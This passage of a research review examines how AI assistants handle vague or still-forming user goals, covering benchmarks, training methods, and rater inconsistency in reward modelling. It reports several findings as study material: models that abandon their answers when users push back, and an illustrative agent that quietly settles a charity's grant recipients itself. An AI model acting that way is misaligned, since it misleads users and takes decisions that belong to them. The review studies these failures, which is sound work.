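| Professional work | 28% | 39% | 88% |
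| Coding | 32% | 42% | 78% |

In professional work and coding, the models usually picked out the right task once the user described it properly, so vague wording caused most of their mistakes. In shopping, however, the average score reached only 28% even with concrete requests, probably because 15 similar toys or travel mugs from one page of search results are hard to tell apart. The shopping scores therefore measure more than how well the models handle vague requests.

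Dai and colleagues also tested whether interpreting vague requests is a skill separate from general ability. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on an ordinary shopping test with clear instructions. With vague requests, they found the right product between 8% of the time (the smallest GPT-5.4) and 54% (the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5). In the other two settings, general ability explained 43% and 50% of the differences between models on a finer measure of how highly they ranked the true task.

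Bigger models sometimes did worse at shopping, but the results don't support a strong conclusion about size. The Qwen3.5 models with 122 billion and 397 billion parameters scored 32% and 24%, well below the 35-billion-parameter model's 54%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. However, larger versions of GPT-5.4 did better than smaller ones, and the largest Qwen and Gemini models led their families in professional work and coding. The 54% is also a little suspicious, because the same model's score fell to 42% when the requests became concrete.

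### Did people do better?

People found the right product 48% of the time and the models 22%, but these figures come from different tests. The human test covered only concrete shopping requests and five products, with 50 people who each had one conversation. On those five products, the best model, GLM-5.1, reached 37% and a typical model about 25%. With so few conversations, people's 11-point lead over GLM-5.1 could easily be luck, though their lead over a typical model probably isn't.

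Some products were also much harder to find than others. Half of the models found the dog treats every time, and 13 of the 14 never found the travel mug. People scored below all 14 models on the study's combined score, which gives credit for near misses and takes off a little for each turn. People who missed the right product apparently tended to put it far down their list.

People seem to have been better than the models at asking questions. When Dai and colleagues had the models guess from transcripts of the human conversations, the typical model's success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could use good answers but hadn't asked the questions that would produce them.

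### Is the problem in the interface or in the model?

Dai and colleagues had already tried the simplest remedy, which was to put an instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). It told every assistant to ask short, targeted questions, one per turn, until it was confident. The GPT-5.4 models still committed to an answer after one or two turns on average in all three settings, while the smallest Qwen3.5 took between six and nine. Each model's timing was much the same in shopping as in coding, so it looks like a habit from training.

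The habit varies, however. In a smaller test with real shoppers who had a particular product in mind, the full-sized GPT-5.4 talked for about 12 turns and found the product half the time. The models also ran with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. A model that can reason before it replies may well notice more gaps, so these scores are a poor guide to how the same models perform with full reasoning.

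A designer could also object that the test rules out the obvious design, which is to show all 15 toys on the screen and let the customer choose. A real shop would do this, but the assistant can't, because it never sees the 15 candidates during the conversation. On this view, the low shopping scores show that talking is a bad way to pick a toy. The objection is weaker for professional work, where nobody has a page of finished options to display.

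Dai and colleagues changed the habit by retraining the smallest Qwen3.5 model on shopping conversations in two ways, with successful examples and with reinforcement learning that rewarded ranking the true product highly. Success with vague requests rose from 15% to 20% with examples and to 24% with reinforcement learning. Confidence changed more. Before training, the model was wrong but fairly confident in 53% of conversations, compared with 19% after reinforcement learning. It was still usually wrong, but usually with low confidence. That would help a product a great deal if the interface told users when confidence was low. The study trained only this model in one setting, so larger models might respond differently.

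### When the goal moves

Users in that test gradually home in on a single task. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) built a harder test called Drift-Bench++, in which users also misstate what they want, change their minds without saying so, and run out of patience.

The researchers started from simulated shopping tasks and customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline, and broke each goal into separate conditions, such as wide-leg jeans, a size and a price limit. Then they garbled the request in one of 11 ways. For example, a shopper might wrongly assume that the shop has no wide-leg jeans and ask for straight ones. They kept a garbled request only if two language models agreed on what had changed and running the task confirmed that the change had the expected effect.

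The simulated user begins with limited patience. Each question uses some of it, and a wrong proposal uses more. The user's goal can change as patience runs down, or because the agent's question made the user reconsider something. The second kind of change is a simple version of the case that the guarantees for assistance games did not cover, where the interaction itself changes what the person wants.

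The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the task. In the last column, the agent also kept a record of what the user wanted, checked each proposal against it, and noted which questions had worked in earlier tasks.

| Setting | User's goal | No questions | Plain questions | Questions with records |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopping | Fixed | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| Shopping | Can change | 53% | 55% | 58% |
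| Retail service | Fixed | 73% | 87% | 86% |
| Retail service | Can change | 50% | 68% | 71% |
| Airline service | Fixed | 57% | 63% | 63% |
| Airline service | Can change | 47% | 55% | 59% |

Asking questions helped a lot in retail service but hardly at all in shopping with a fixed goal. Keeping records made almost no difference until goals could change, which makes sense because a record is mainly useful when something in it goes out of date. Every method did worse when goals changed. In retail service, when an agent that asked plain questions failed after a change of goal, its final answer would have been right for the old goal 72% of the time.

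Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7-max, Doubao-2.0-pro and GLM-4.7. The first two are newer than the GPT and Qwen models that Dai and colleagues tested. GPT-5.5 got the best retail result, 80% with records. In shopping with records, 76% of its questions were about something it still needed to know, but it uncovered everything the user had left out in only 13% of the relevant conversations, so asking good questions is apparently not enough. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, which could do considerably better.

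The kind of user mattered as much as the kind of agent. With plain questions in retail service, the agent succeeded 77% of the time with simulated users who relied on others for guidance and 41% of the time with users who avoided decisions. An interface that works well for the first group may therefore fail the second. The charity's director, who has been putting off a decision, could belong to either group.

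### A deployed agent

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at ByteDance, also studied 16,596 sessions from ten weeks of real use of an agent product they don't name. They had two language models judge whether later messages corrected or changed the original request. Where the two judges agreed, 23.7% of sessions showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. Those sessions needed more tool calls (steps in which the agent uses a program or website) and got lower quality scores.

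This is better evidence of how common the problem is than the laboratory bets or photographs, but it isn't a figure for all requests, because the study included only sessions with at least two messages from the user. It leaves out people who asked once, got what they wanted and left, as well as people like the director, who asked once, got a plausible plan and never noticed the choice inside it.

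The product-design view is convincing for mismatches that users do correct. The company can find them in its own logs. They use up its computing time and give its customers worse results, so it has strong business reasons to fix them without help from alignment researchers.

### An answer in the file

Both benchmarks require a right answer for scoring, which limits what they can show about undecided people. In the test by Dai and colleagues, the true task exists before the conversation starts. The simulated user doesn't know it at first, which looks like unformed intent, but every change in the user's thinking leads towards that task.

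Suppose the charity's director were one of these users, and the answer file contained "older people who live alone". An assistant might lead the director through the charity's record, its budget and the local need, and the director might thoughtfully decide to help young people. The benchmark would mark that conversation as a failure, but it would give full marks to an assistant that could read the file, even though that assistant hadn't helped the director decide.

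Drift-Bench++ lets the simulated user's goal change, but each new goal comes from a set of alternatives that the researchers prepared and checked beforehand. After a change, the user again has a complete but hidden goal, which the agent has to discover. Discovering it is a useful skill, but the benchmark doesn't test what an agent does when the user has not yet formed a goal.

Dai and colleagues list real uncertainty, contradiction and drifting preferences among the things their simulated users can't fully reproduce. When they compared the simulation with human users, they asked people about past purchases, because they saw no way to capture a real person's vague intent in the test. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their method suits tasks with clear conditions better than open-ended ones.

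The two studies support the conclusion that models of early and mid-2026 were often bad at finding out what users wanted, and that better questions, better records and some training all helped. These findings cover unspoken intent and part of changing intent, but they do little to settle the dispute over unformed intent.

### Training for the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) come closer to studying real indecision in *CollabLLM*, because they tested their system on people who were writing something new. They argue that standard training rewards each reply separately, which favours a complete answer now over a question that would lead to a better answer later. They instead have a second language model play the user for a few more turns during training, then reward the reply according to how good the eventual result is, how engaging the conversation was, and how little the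 user had to read and write.

They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and compared the trained model with the original and with a version prompted to ask questions. On coding problems with simulated users, the original passed 9.3% of tests, the prompted version 11% and the best-scoring trained version 14%. On math problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 12.5% with prompting and up to 16.5% with training.

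Then 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Each participant first picked a topic and answered a few short questions about it, which was meant to imitate starting with only a rough idea. People who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original and finished 10.4% sooner. They also finished 15.6% sooner than those with the prompted version, which kept asking unnecessary questions. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

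This supports half of the product-design view. Customers notice better questions, at least after eight or more turns of conversation, so the second test looks easier to pass than the director's case suggested. But new training worked best, and the instruction to ask, which any product team could have added in an afternoon, didn't save any time.

The training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions, which can frustrate users. On a separate set of questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

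One user of the trained assistant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", which sounds much more like forming a goal than recovering one. The training hadn't aimed at that, since for the writing tasks it rewarded the model for final documents that resembled an existing article the simulated user had in mind from the start. (A later method, DiscoverLLM, trains for discovery more directly.) The human participants had no such article, and they rated their documents as soon as they finished, so nobody knows whether a week later they still liked what they had decided to say.

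## The view that alignment should include helping people form goals

Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM to find out what its user wanted. Jo and colleagues, four researchers at MIT, argue that this is the wrong aim when the user hasn't decided yet. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People often turn to an AI before they have formed their goals.
2. The AI treats the prompt as a complete statement of what they want, and makes the remaining decisions itself.
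3. The failures that follow come from how developers train models, as well as from interfaces and users' own habits.
4. So alignment research has to deal with them.

They call these failures "Fantasia interactions", after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and falls asleep while it floods the room. The comparison is imperfect because Mickey knew he didn't want a flood. The broom is therefore more like the boat in CoastRunners than the charity's agent, since the charity's director had no further wish that the agent could ignore.

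The betting experiments and the experience of mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve support the claim that people start early, at least for some tasks. Dai and colleagues found that some models committed to an answer after a turn or two, even when told to keep asking questions. There is also decent evidence about training. *STaR-GATE* (2024), a paper on teaching models to ask questions, cites research linking reinforcement learning from human feedback to fewer attempts at follow-up questions. The claim that this belongs in alignment research is harder to defend, because many faults that come from training are not alignment problems.

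### From support to responsibility

The first version of *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, from April 2026, called in its abstract for "cognitive support by actively helping users form and refine their intent". The revised paper concludes instead that researchers should optimise how "cognitive responsibility" is divided, meaning which parts of a task the AI carries out and which parts the user has to think through.

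An assistant that supported every unformed intent would have to consult the director about fonts. The revised claim is an improvement because it lets the director leave the application form to the assistant while still choosing the recipients.

But the new claim also covers people who know exactly what they want. One of the examples is a student who asks an AI to solve a problem set. The student's goal is clear, and the worry is that achieving it will teach the student nothing. Anyone who objects needs a view about which thinking the student ought to do, whatever the student wants. A school can decide that for homework, and trustees might decide it for a charity, but it is much less clear who decides when an adult asks for a birthday poem.

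### Three failures in one grants plan

Jo and colleagues describe three main failures, and the grants plan could involve all of them.

Premature execution means carrying out a request before the user has settled what it should achieve. The agent did this when it wrote eligibility rules for a programme before anyone had chosen its recipients.

False satisfaction occurs when a result feels like progress but works against the user's longer-term goals. The director was pleased to save a month, but might be less satisfied a year later after learning how many lonely pensioners live nearby.

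Anchoring means that an early suggestion shapes what the user thinks afterwards. The director might consider whether the age limit should be 25 or 30 without asking whether the programme needs one.

These can come apart. A director who tears up the plan at once has suffered premature execution but not false satisfaction.

### Working out how far the user has got

The proposed remedy is to train models to fit each reply to the user's progress. On every turn, the AI would:

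1. Infer what kind of task this is and what stages people usually go through in it.
2. Infer which stage the user has reached.
3. Choose a reply that suits that stage.

The AI would then repeat the process with the user's next message. Someone with a vague idea for a story would get questions about how to turn it into a narrative, while someone with a full outline would get a first draft. The AI could also suggest kinds of help the user hadn't considered, or ask for missing facts. Users could start at any stage and needn't follow a fixed order.

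For the charity, the agent might recognise that the director was still choosing a purpose and set out what the programme could achieve for each group. It would write the application form after the director had chosen.

A system needs to judge how far a user's goal has formed, because the same question can serve different purposes. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of 198 papers, finds that similar-looking features often address different problems: discovering a preference, filling in a detail, or communicating a decision the user has already made. For example, one director might quickly answer "Who are the grants for?", while another might need a month to think about it.

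Jo and colleagues admit that prompts and similar signals are "incredibly weak proxies" for what a user is thinking. A one-line request can come from someone who has thought about it for weeks. Errors also add up across the three steps. If the AI got each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three right on only 73% of turns.

Remembering the user's past requests would be of limited help, because people are most likely to be undecided about unfamiliar tasks, where there is little history to use.

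### What the proposed measures miss

Jo and colleagues propose a measure for each failure. Their measure of premature execution multiplies how far the AI's reply commits to a finished result by how unclear the user still is and by how many revisions follow. Commitment and clarity both run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the director's clarity is 0.2, the agent returns a nearly finished plan with a commitment of 0.9, and the director revises it five times. The score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) × 5 = 3.6. A rough sketch with a commitment of 0.2 and the same number of revisions would score 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.8.

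The director in the original example was happy with the plan and revised nothing, so the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0 = 0. The formula doesn't count people who never notice that the AI made a choice for them. It also treats every revision as a problem, although the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve learned what they wanted by revising.

To detect false satisfaction, researchers have to compare how good a result seems at the time with how well it serves the user later. Asking people again after a month would be easy and would improve on asking them only when they finish. But a poor rating later might reflect a cut in the charity's funding, and a good one might show only that the director had got used to the programme. People may also defend a result they would not have chosen, as participants in the choice-blindness experiments defended faces they had rejected a few seconds earlier.

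The measure of anchoring is how closely the final version resembles the AI's first suggestion. But the two may be alike because the suggestion was good, and they may look quite different even when anchoring was strong, for example if the director rewrites every paragraph but keeps the under-25 rule.

A better test would be to randomly give similar directors different first drafts, some with a plan for young people and others with a plan for older people. If most directors in each group end up helping the people their first draft was for, the draft is probably determining their choice. Jo and colleagues point out that no user can live through both versions of a conversation. The test therefore couldn't show whether the draft changed any one director's choice, but it could still measure the average effect across many directors.

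### Eleven prompts

Jo and colleagues also tested CollabLLM and STaR-GATE on 11 prompts of their own about writing, study advice, maths and coding. They ran each prompt with and without some background about the user, then judged the replies themselves. They concluded that CollabLLM often finished the job too soon and that STaR-GATE produced too many pointless questions. When the user wanted to improve a paragraph of a children's story, for example, one of STaR-GATE's questions was about the user's "social life".

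Jo and colleagues' judgements are hard to rely on because similar responses get different marks. When a student doesn't understand a proof, STaR-GATE asks which aspects of such proofs are most challenging and how the student likes to learn, and Jo and colleagues mark this as a failure. But they mark STaR-GATE as correct when it asks a student confused by the formal definition of a limit which aspects are most challenging and how the student would like them explained.

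One analysis faults CollabLLM for giving a beginner a full solution without asking anything, but the printed reply ends by asking which features the beginner wants to start with. It also mentions a detail about the beginner's teacher that the model wasn't supposed to have in that run.

Several prompts test intent that is unspoken rather than unformed. In one, a maths student asks for the eigenvalues of a matrix, and the background explains that the student doesn't understand why the method subtracts a term along the diagonal. The student could have mentioned this confusion in the request. The advice cases come closer to unformed intent, since somebody who keeps putting off homework may not know why. But the 11 hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures are, and they don't test the routing proposal, which is still a research agenda.

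### Better users, simpler tools or less effort

Jo and colleagues consider three alternatives to their view, and their account of how these failures arise suggests an answer to each.

One approach is to teach people to write better prompts, but to write a precise prompt, people must first examine their own goals, which is tiring. This seems true of the charity director, since no prompting course covers whom a charity should help. A course could still teach people to ask for three different plans instead of one, which takes very little effort.

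Another option is to build predictable tools that follow instructions and leave the thinking to people. Current assistants don't do this, because they fill gaps without being told to. A predictable tool might return the grants plan with the recipients left blank, and that design is quite attractive. Predictability also counts against routing, because a professional who gets a draft on Monday and reflective questions on Tuesday, after two similar requests, has good reason to be annoyed. An AI that always marked its choices would be easier to work with.

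One can also accept that people want to make as little effort as possible, and reply that saving effort now can cause trouble later. Jo and colleagues discuss "vibe coding", where a programmer takes code that works without worrying about why. This can be reasonable at first, then backfire when bugs appear because of design choices that the programmer never made or understood. The reply works when saving effort does cause trouble later, but for a toast or a weekend in Lisbon, it often won't. The revised claim can allow for this, since handing over a decision is one way to divide responsibility, but the AI then has to tell whether the user handed over the decision deliberately or overlooked it.

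### Training with users who cannot answer

In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to train models for the situation that CollabLLM leaves out. Their example is a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, but the user can't say why, and a question about tone doesn't help. The user finds an emotional draft too intense and a calmer one too distant, and only then realises that they want something revealing but restrained.

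To create simulated users like this, Kim and colleagues start from finished works, such as short stories. A language model lists a story's specific features, makes them vaguer in stages, and arranges them in "intent trees". One branch might go from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat" to "a tabby cat".

The simulated user starts with a few of the vague wants at the top. To reveal the next one down, the assistant has to ask about it specifically or produce something that includes it. Near misses count a little, so several drafts about dogs may help the user realise that they want a cat. Until then, the user can only say something like "maybe another type of pet?"

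The assistant earns a point for each want it uncovers and loses up to one point for a long reply. In the first stages of training, the penalty was 0.001 points for each token (a word or part of a word) beyond 250, so a 650-token reply that uncovered two wants would score 2 − 0.4 = 1.6.

Kim and colleagues trained small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on stories, news articles and drawings. They tested the models on new simulated users in five-turn conversations. The table shows the percentage of users' wants that the models uncovered, excluding those that every model or no model found.

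| Model and task | Original | Told to help users discover their wants | CollabLLM | Best DiscoverLLM version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, stories | 38.2 | 37.7 | 37.3 | 42.4 |
| Llama, articles | 49.1 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawings | 45.6 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, stories | 35.2 | 39.0 | – | 45.2 |
| Qwen, articles | 40.7 | 41.3 | – | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawings | 47.0 | 47.0 | – | 48.9 |

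The training helped in five of the six rows, although the last column shows the best of several trained versions for each row, which slightly overstates the benefit. The advantage also held when other language models played the user.

CollabLLM and the Llama model with special instructions both did worse than the original Llama, mainly because they asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. This is partly a result of the design, since Kim and colleagues built users who can't answer such questions. But if real users are similar, the result is a problem for a routing system that holds back its draft and asks questions early. The side-by-side outputs that Subramonyam and colleagues recommend would give people something to react to without anchoring them to a single polished draft. In one test conversation, the trained model offered three directions for a story after vague feedback,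 and the user realized they wanted a cyberpunk setting.

Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with the original Qwen model, the same model with special instructions, or a trained version. The interaction was rated at least 8 out of 10 by 84% of people who used the trained version, 80% who used the original and 72% who used the model with special instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the trained version beat the original by one person, 21 to 20. People who used the trained version also rated their finished writing higher. One said that it "anticipated what I was thinking", while another complained that it removed an idea they had asked it to adjust.

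### Are the simulated users really undecided?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of goals rather than their construction. The simulated user can't ask for the tabby cat, but the cat is already in the file because the tree was built backwards from a finished story. Similarly, the user in the model by Chan and colleagues doesn't know which option is best but can find out.

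As in the tests by Dai and colleagues, an agent would score well for leading the charity's director to a predetermined answer, even if the director had good reason to choose a different one.

The method also assumes that users never abandon a want once they have discovered it. Kim and colleagues tested this in their study with real people and found genuine reversals, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme, in only 4 of the 75 conversations. However, people checked only the reversals that a language model had flagged, and the model may have missed others. Sticking with a choice also doesn't show that the user had that want before the conversation. Somebody might accept a cat because the AI suggested one, and then happily write about it for the rest of the conversation.

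Even so, this improves on simulated users who have a complete answer ready, and it probably fits a lot of creative work. It provides much less evidence about choices like the director's, where people may have to create a priority.

### Goals that people can edit

All this happens within a single conversation, while the director's thinking may take weeks. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft propose a lasting record of a person's goals that both the person and their AI systems can use. They suggest describing each goal under seven headings: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. "Why" links the goal to a broader one, and "how" links it to smaller ones. The record also shows who proposed each goal, how it has changed, and whether its owner has endorsed it.

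The grant recipients would fit under "who else", which covers stakeholders and intended audiences. An empty entry there would have shown the gap in the director's request. If the agent had filled it with "people under 25", that would have appeared in the record as a suggestion awaiting approval.

Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people listing their objectives left out some that they later recognised as important, which is a reason to let an AI suggest goals. They also cite a 2026 study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals from an AI, even though the AI's goals were equally relevant and better worded. So they want AI to help propose and revise goals, but they want people to shape and endorse them.

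The AI would infer many of these suggestions from documents, messages and meetings, which show what people have done rather than what they want next. An employer could also use the record to monitor staff, and someone has to keep it up to date.

Another difficulty is that people like to fill empty boxes. A director might type "young people" under "who else" just to finish the form. Molinaro and colleagues accept that exploratory work may need goals that stay provisional, so the record should probably let people write "undecided" and keep that answer.

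Nobody has yet shown that such a record improves decisions. Molinaro and colleagues call it "infrastructure for alignment rather than a solution to alignment itself", because an AI can store a goal accurately and still act against it.

### When a training problem is also an alignment problem

A model may get the dates of obscure battles wrong because its training included few books about them. That is a training problem, but hardly anyone would call it an alignment problem. So even if training causes premature execution, Jo and colleagues still need to show that it is an alignment problem.

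A broader definition of alignment could include helping people form goals. *SPEAR* (2026) defines alignment as an ongoing process in which people and AI systems build and repair shared understanding, appropriate agency and well-judged reliance, and it treats this as an interaction-design problem. Under that definition, the grants plan belongs to both alignment and interaction design, but only because of how "alignment" is defined. A confusing menu might also count as an alignment failure.

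Jo and colleagues also make a practical argument for combining two fields. Machine-learning researchers know how to retrain general-purpose models but usually assume that users have a fixed intent. Researchers in human-computer interaction know that people form intentions as they go but mostly build tools for one kind of task. Combining the two makes sense, but this is an argument about who has the right skills, and a product team with access to the model could also do the retraining.

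It may be more useful to ask whether the failure would disappear in a more capable model. A model that fills gaps because it doesn't notice them should improve as it gets better at understanding people. But if training rewards answers that look complete, a more capable model may produce plans that users are less likely to question. Its developers would have rewarded the wrong thing, as happened with the CoastRunners boat, and most researchers would recognise that as an alignment problem.

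Current evidence doesn't settle which of these is happening, and Dai and colleagues' tests gave mixed results on whether larger models handle vague requests better. Researchers could compare models of different abilities after identical training and check whether the more capable ones report the gaps they detect.

### The standards of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's preferences can't be the target for a general-purpose assistant, because they can be incomplete, change over time and depend on context. The assistant should instead meet the standards of its role. It would still learn what its user prefers, but those standards would determine how it uses that knowledge and what it does when the user has no preference.

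In their account, a good assistant recognises that some choices are hard. It doesn't pretend to know which option is better, but helps the person make an informed choice while staying neutral. It also lets people's values change without manipulating them, and respects the interests of others. By these standards, it was clear what the charity's agent should have done, even though the director had no clear goal. It should have explained the choice of recipients and let the director decide.

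Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train models in roughly this way. People who rate answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they would want for themselves. The ratings therefore teach the model a standard for assistants. A developer could add the criterion that an answer shouldn't settle an important choice for the user without saying so. If training then taught the model to hide such choices, the model would fail to meet the standard it was meant to learn. For anyone who accepts this view of alignment, that supplies the step missing from the argument by Jo and colleagues.

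Preferences may still be a good enough target for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list of standards for general assistants, and want the people affected to negotiate the standards.

Those people will disagree. The director's one-line request called for an agent that would settle the small details of the application form without asking, as a good secretary would, but leave the choice of recipients to the director, as a good adviser would. The agent would have had to work that out for itself.

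## What ill-formed intent does to training feedback and oversight

The grants plan affected one charity. Ill-formed intent could have wider effects if it also influences a model's training data or people's checks on its work. That could happen when raters must pick a winner despite having no preference, when people change their standards while grading, or when an agent on a long task makes many choices that the user left open.

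### Ten raters with no preference

A developer might show ten raters two replies to "plan our new grants programme", one with a plan for young people and the other with a plan for older people. The raters don't know the charity and see no reason to favour either group, but the form requires a choice. Seven might pick the plan for young people because its budget is in a neat table.

Developers use such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers to predict which ones raters will pick. The assistant then learns to write answers that score highly. In the usual formula, Bradley–Terry, the chance that a rater picks the first answer is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−g</sup>), where g is its score minus the other answer's score. A 7–3 split gives g = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The reward model now scores the plan for young people higher, although none of the ten raters thinks that young people should get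 the money or that a table should decide the matter.

If all ten had tossed coins, they would have split evenly only about 25% of the time. A developer who kept only the majority's choice would have recorded a winner in the other 75% of cases. Even a tie would only mark the two answers as equally good, although they differ in something the director has to decide.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that forced choices can also make a rational person look error-prone. A rater might care about both unemployment and loneliness but have no fixed view of how much each matters. On the earlier scores for the grants plans, the plan for young people wins whenever unemployment gets more than 40% of the weight. If the weight the rater gives unemployment averages 50% but varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 10 points, they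 will pick that plan about 84% of the time.

The other 16% aren't slips, though they look like them. A careless rater would sometimes choose the over-budget plan for young people even though the affordable one is better on both counts, but this rater never would.

In the paper's model, if an AI is certain what a person wants and thinks that person makes mistakes, leaving a decision to them is never its best option. Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare could therefore lead the AI to overrule someone who had made no mistakes. The paper proposes letting people say when they can't compare two options, and proves that no other action then beats deferring to a fully rational person. Real people are not fully rational, and an AI that stays uncertain may defer anyway, so the result is mainly a warning against combining forced choices with an overconfident AI.

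*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) considers a similar remedy, in which raters mark every option they find reasonable. If all ten raters marked both grants plans, the developer could see that the request was underspecified.

### How consistent real raters are

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%). The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to use when testing their reward model.

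Ten people is a small sample, and some may have had good reasons to change their minds. But they were judging answers to their own questions, so their inconsistency can't have come from guessing what somebody else wanted.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One rater saw the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. This rater probably had no view about the reply.

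Raters can also disagree because of the request itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of answers. Raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and found that about a fifth involved an underspecified request. In one case, a user asked a model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described being a server, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user's input.

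Reward models handled such cases badly. On average, one trained on majority choices gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning when raters clearly agreed, and still gave it 66% when most raters had called the pair a tie. This measure exaggerates the problem a little, since even a tiny random lean towards either answer pushes it above 50%. Zhang and colleagues also found that language models used as judges tend to pick a clear winner where people disagree, and can mark an assistant down for asking about an underspecified request. A developer who relied on such a judge could end up training the charity's agent not to ask whom the grants are for.

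### When averaging helps

Reward models learn from many thousands of choices, so random errors largely cancel out. If 1,000 raters choose between the two grants plans by tossing a coin, each plan will usually get between 47% and 53% of the choices. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on clean labels scored 84% on a standard test where chance was 50%, and still scored 76% when half of its training labels were arbitrary.

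Averaging doesn't help when raters break ties in the same way. If seven in ten people choose the neat table, asking 10,000 people only measures that 70% more precisely, and the gap in scores stays at 0.85. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point with a much smaller shift, from 50% to 53%, which gives a gap of about 0.12. Further training can then make the favoured feature more common in the assistant's answers.

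According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a panel of k evaluators whose biases have correlation ρ removes bias only as well as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent evaluators would. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve evaluators remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. The panel's random error falls to 29% of a single evaluator's, so the panel looks much more reliable but is almost as biased.

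There is some evidence that real inconsistency goes with lower harm scores. In the dataset about harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest. Part of that gap could arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests, but the researchers say nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

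In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for choice blindness in AI feedback. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, and after some choices the next page showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they preferred it. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. Asking raters to explain their choices is therefore a poor way of checking that they had a preference. The result doesn't mean that 91% of training labels are wrong, because the raters had made their real choices before the swap.

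In a second experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels used to train two small reward models. Reversing about 16% of labels for one model and 33% for the other halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The usual accuracy test barely reflected the early damage, falling by less than one percentage point after 10% of labels had been reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left most of the signal intact, but reversing the 30% with the closest calls nearly destroyed it.

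People are least likely to have a settled preference on close calls. The experiment reversed every close call, but raters without a settled preference would reverse only about half of them if they guessed, unless a shared habit determined their choices.

Replacing the raters with AI doesn't obviously solve this. In one of Wu's comparisons, 13 language models abandoned their original choice in a median of 91% of cases when a user pushed back, though most were older models.

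A shared habit, such as preferring neat tables, matters little if it only affects the choice between answers that are equally good for the user. It could do harm if the reward model applies it more widely, for instance by giving higher scores to plans that look finished even when the user still has something important to decide.

### Standards that change during grading

Raters can also start with a definite standard and revise it once they see what the AI produces. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine software practitioners who had built products on language models.

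Each participant received 100 tweets and a model that picked out well-known people, places or organisations from each tweet. They used a tool called EvalGen to produce a set of automatic checks for the model's answers. EvalGen could suggest criteria, such as "no hashtags", and write several possible checks for each. While it worked, the participant marked answers good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched those marks. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud throughout.

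The participants needed criteria to grade answers, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad answer, and five reinterpreted one they already had. For example, two others began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns.

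One participant twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. This gave EvalGen a standard that the participant no longer held, even though it looked like careful grading. At the end, participants' ratings of how well the checks matched their marks ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The main reason for low confidence was that people were still unsure of their own criteria.

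The charity's director could run into this when checking the agent's rejection letters. After approving ten for their tone, the director notices that the eleventh doesn't tell the applicant how to appeal. The first ten may have the same fault, but they are already marked as good. An automatic check based on those marks would keep approving letters that don't explain how to appeal.

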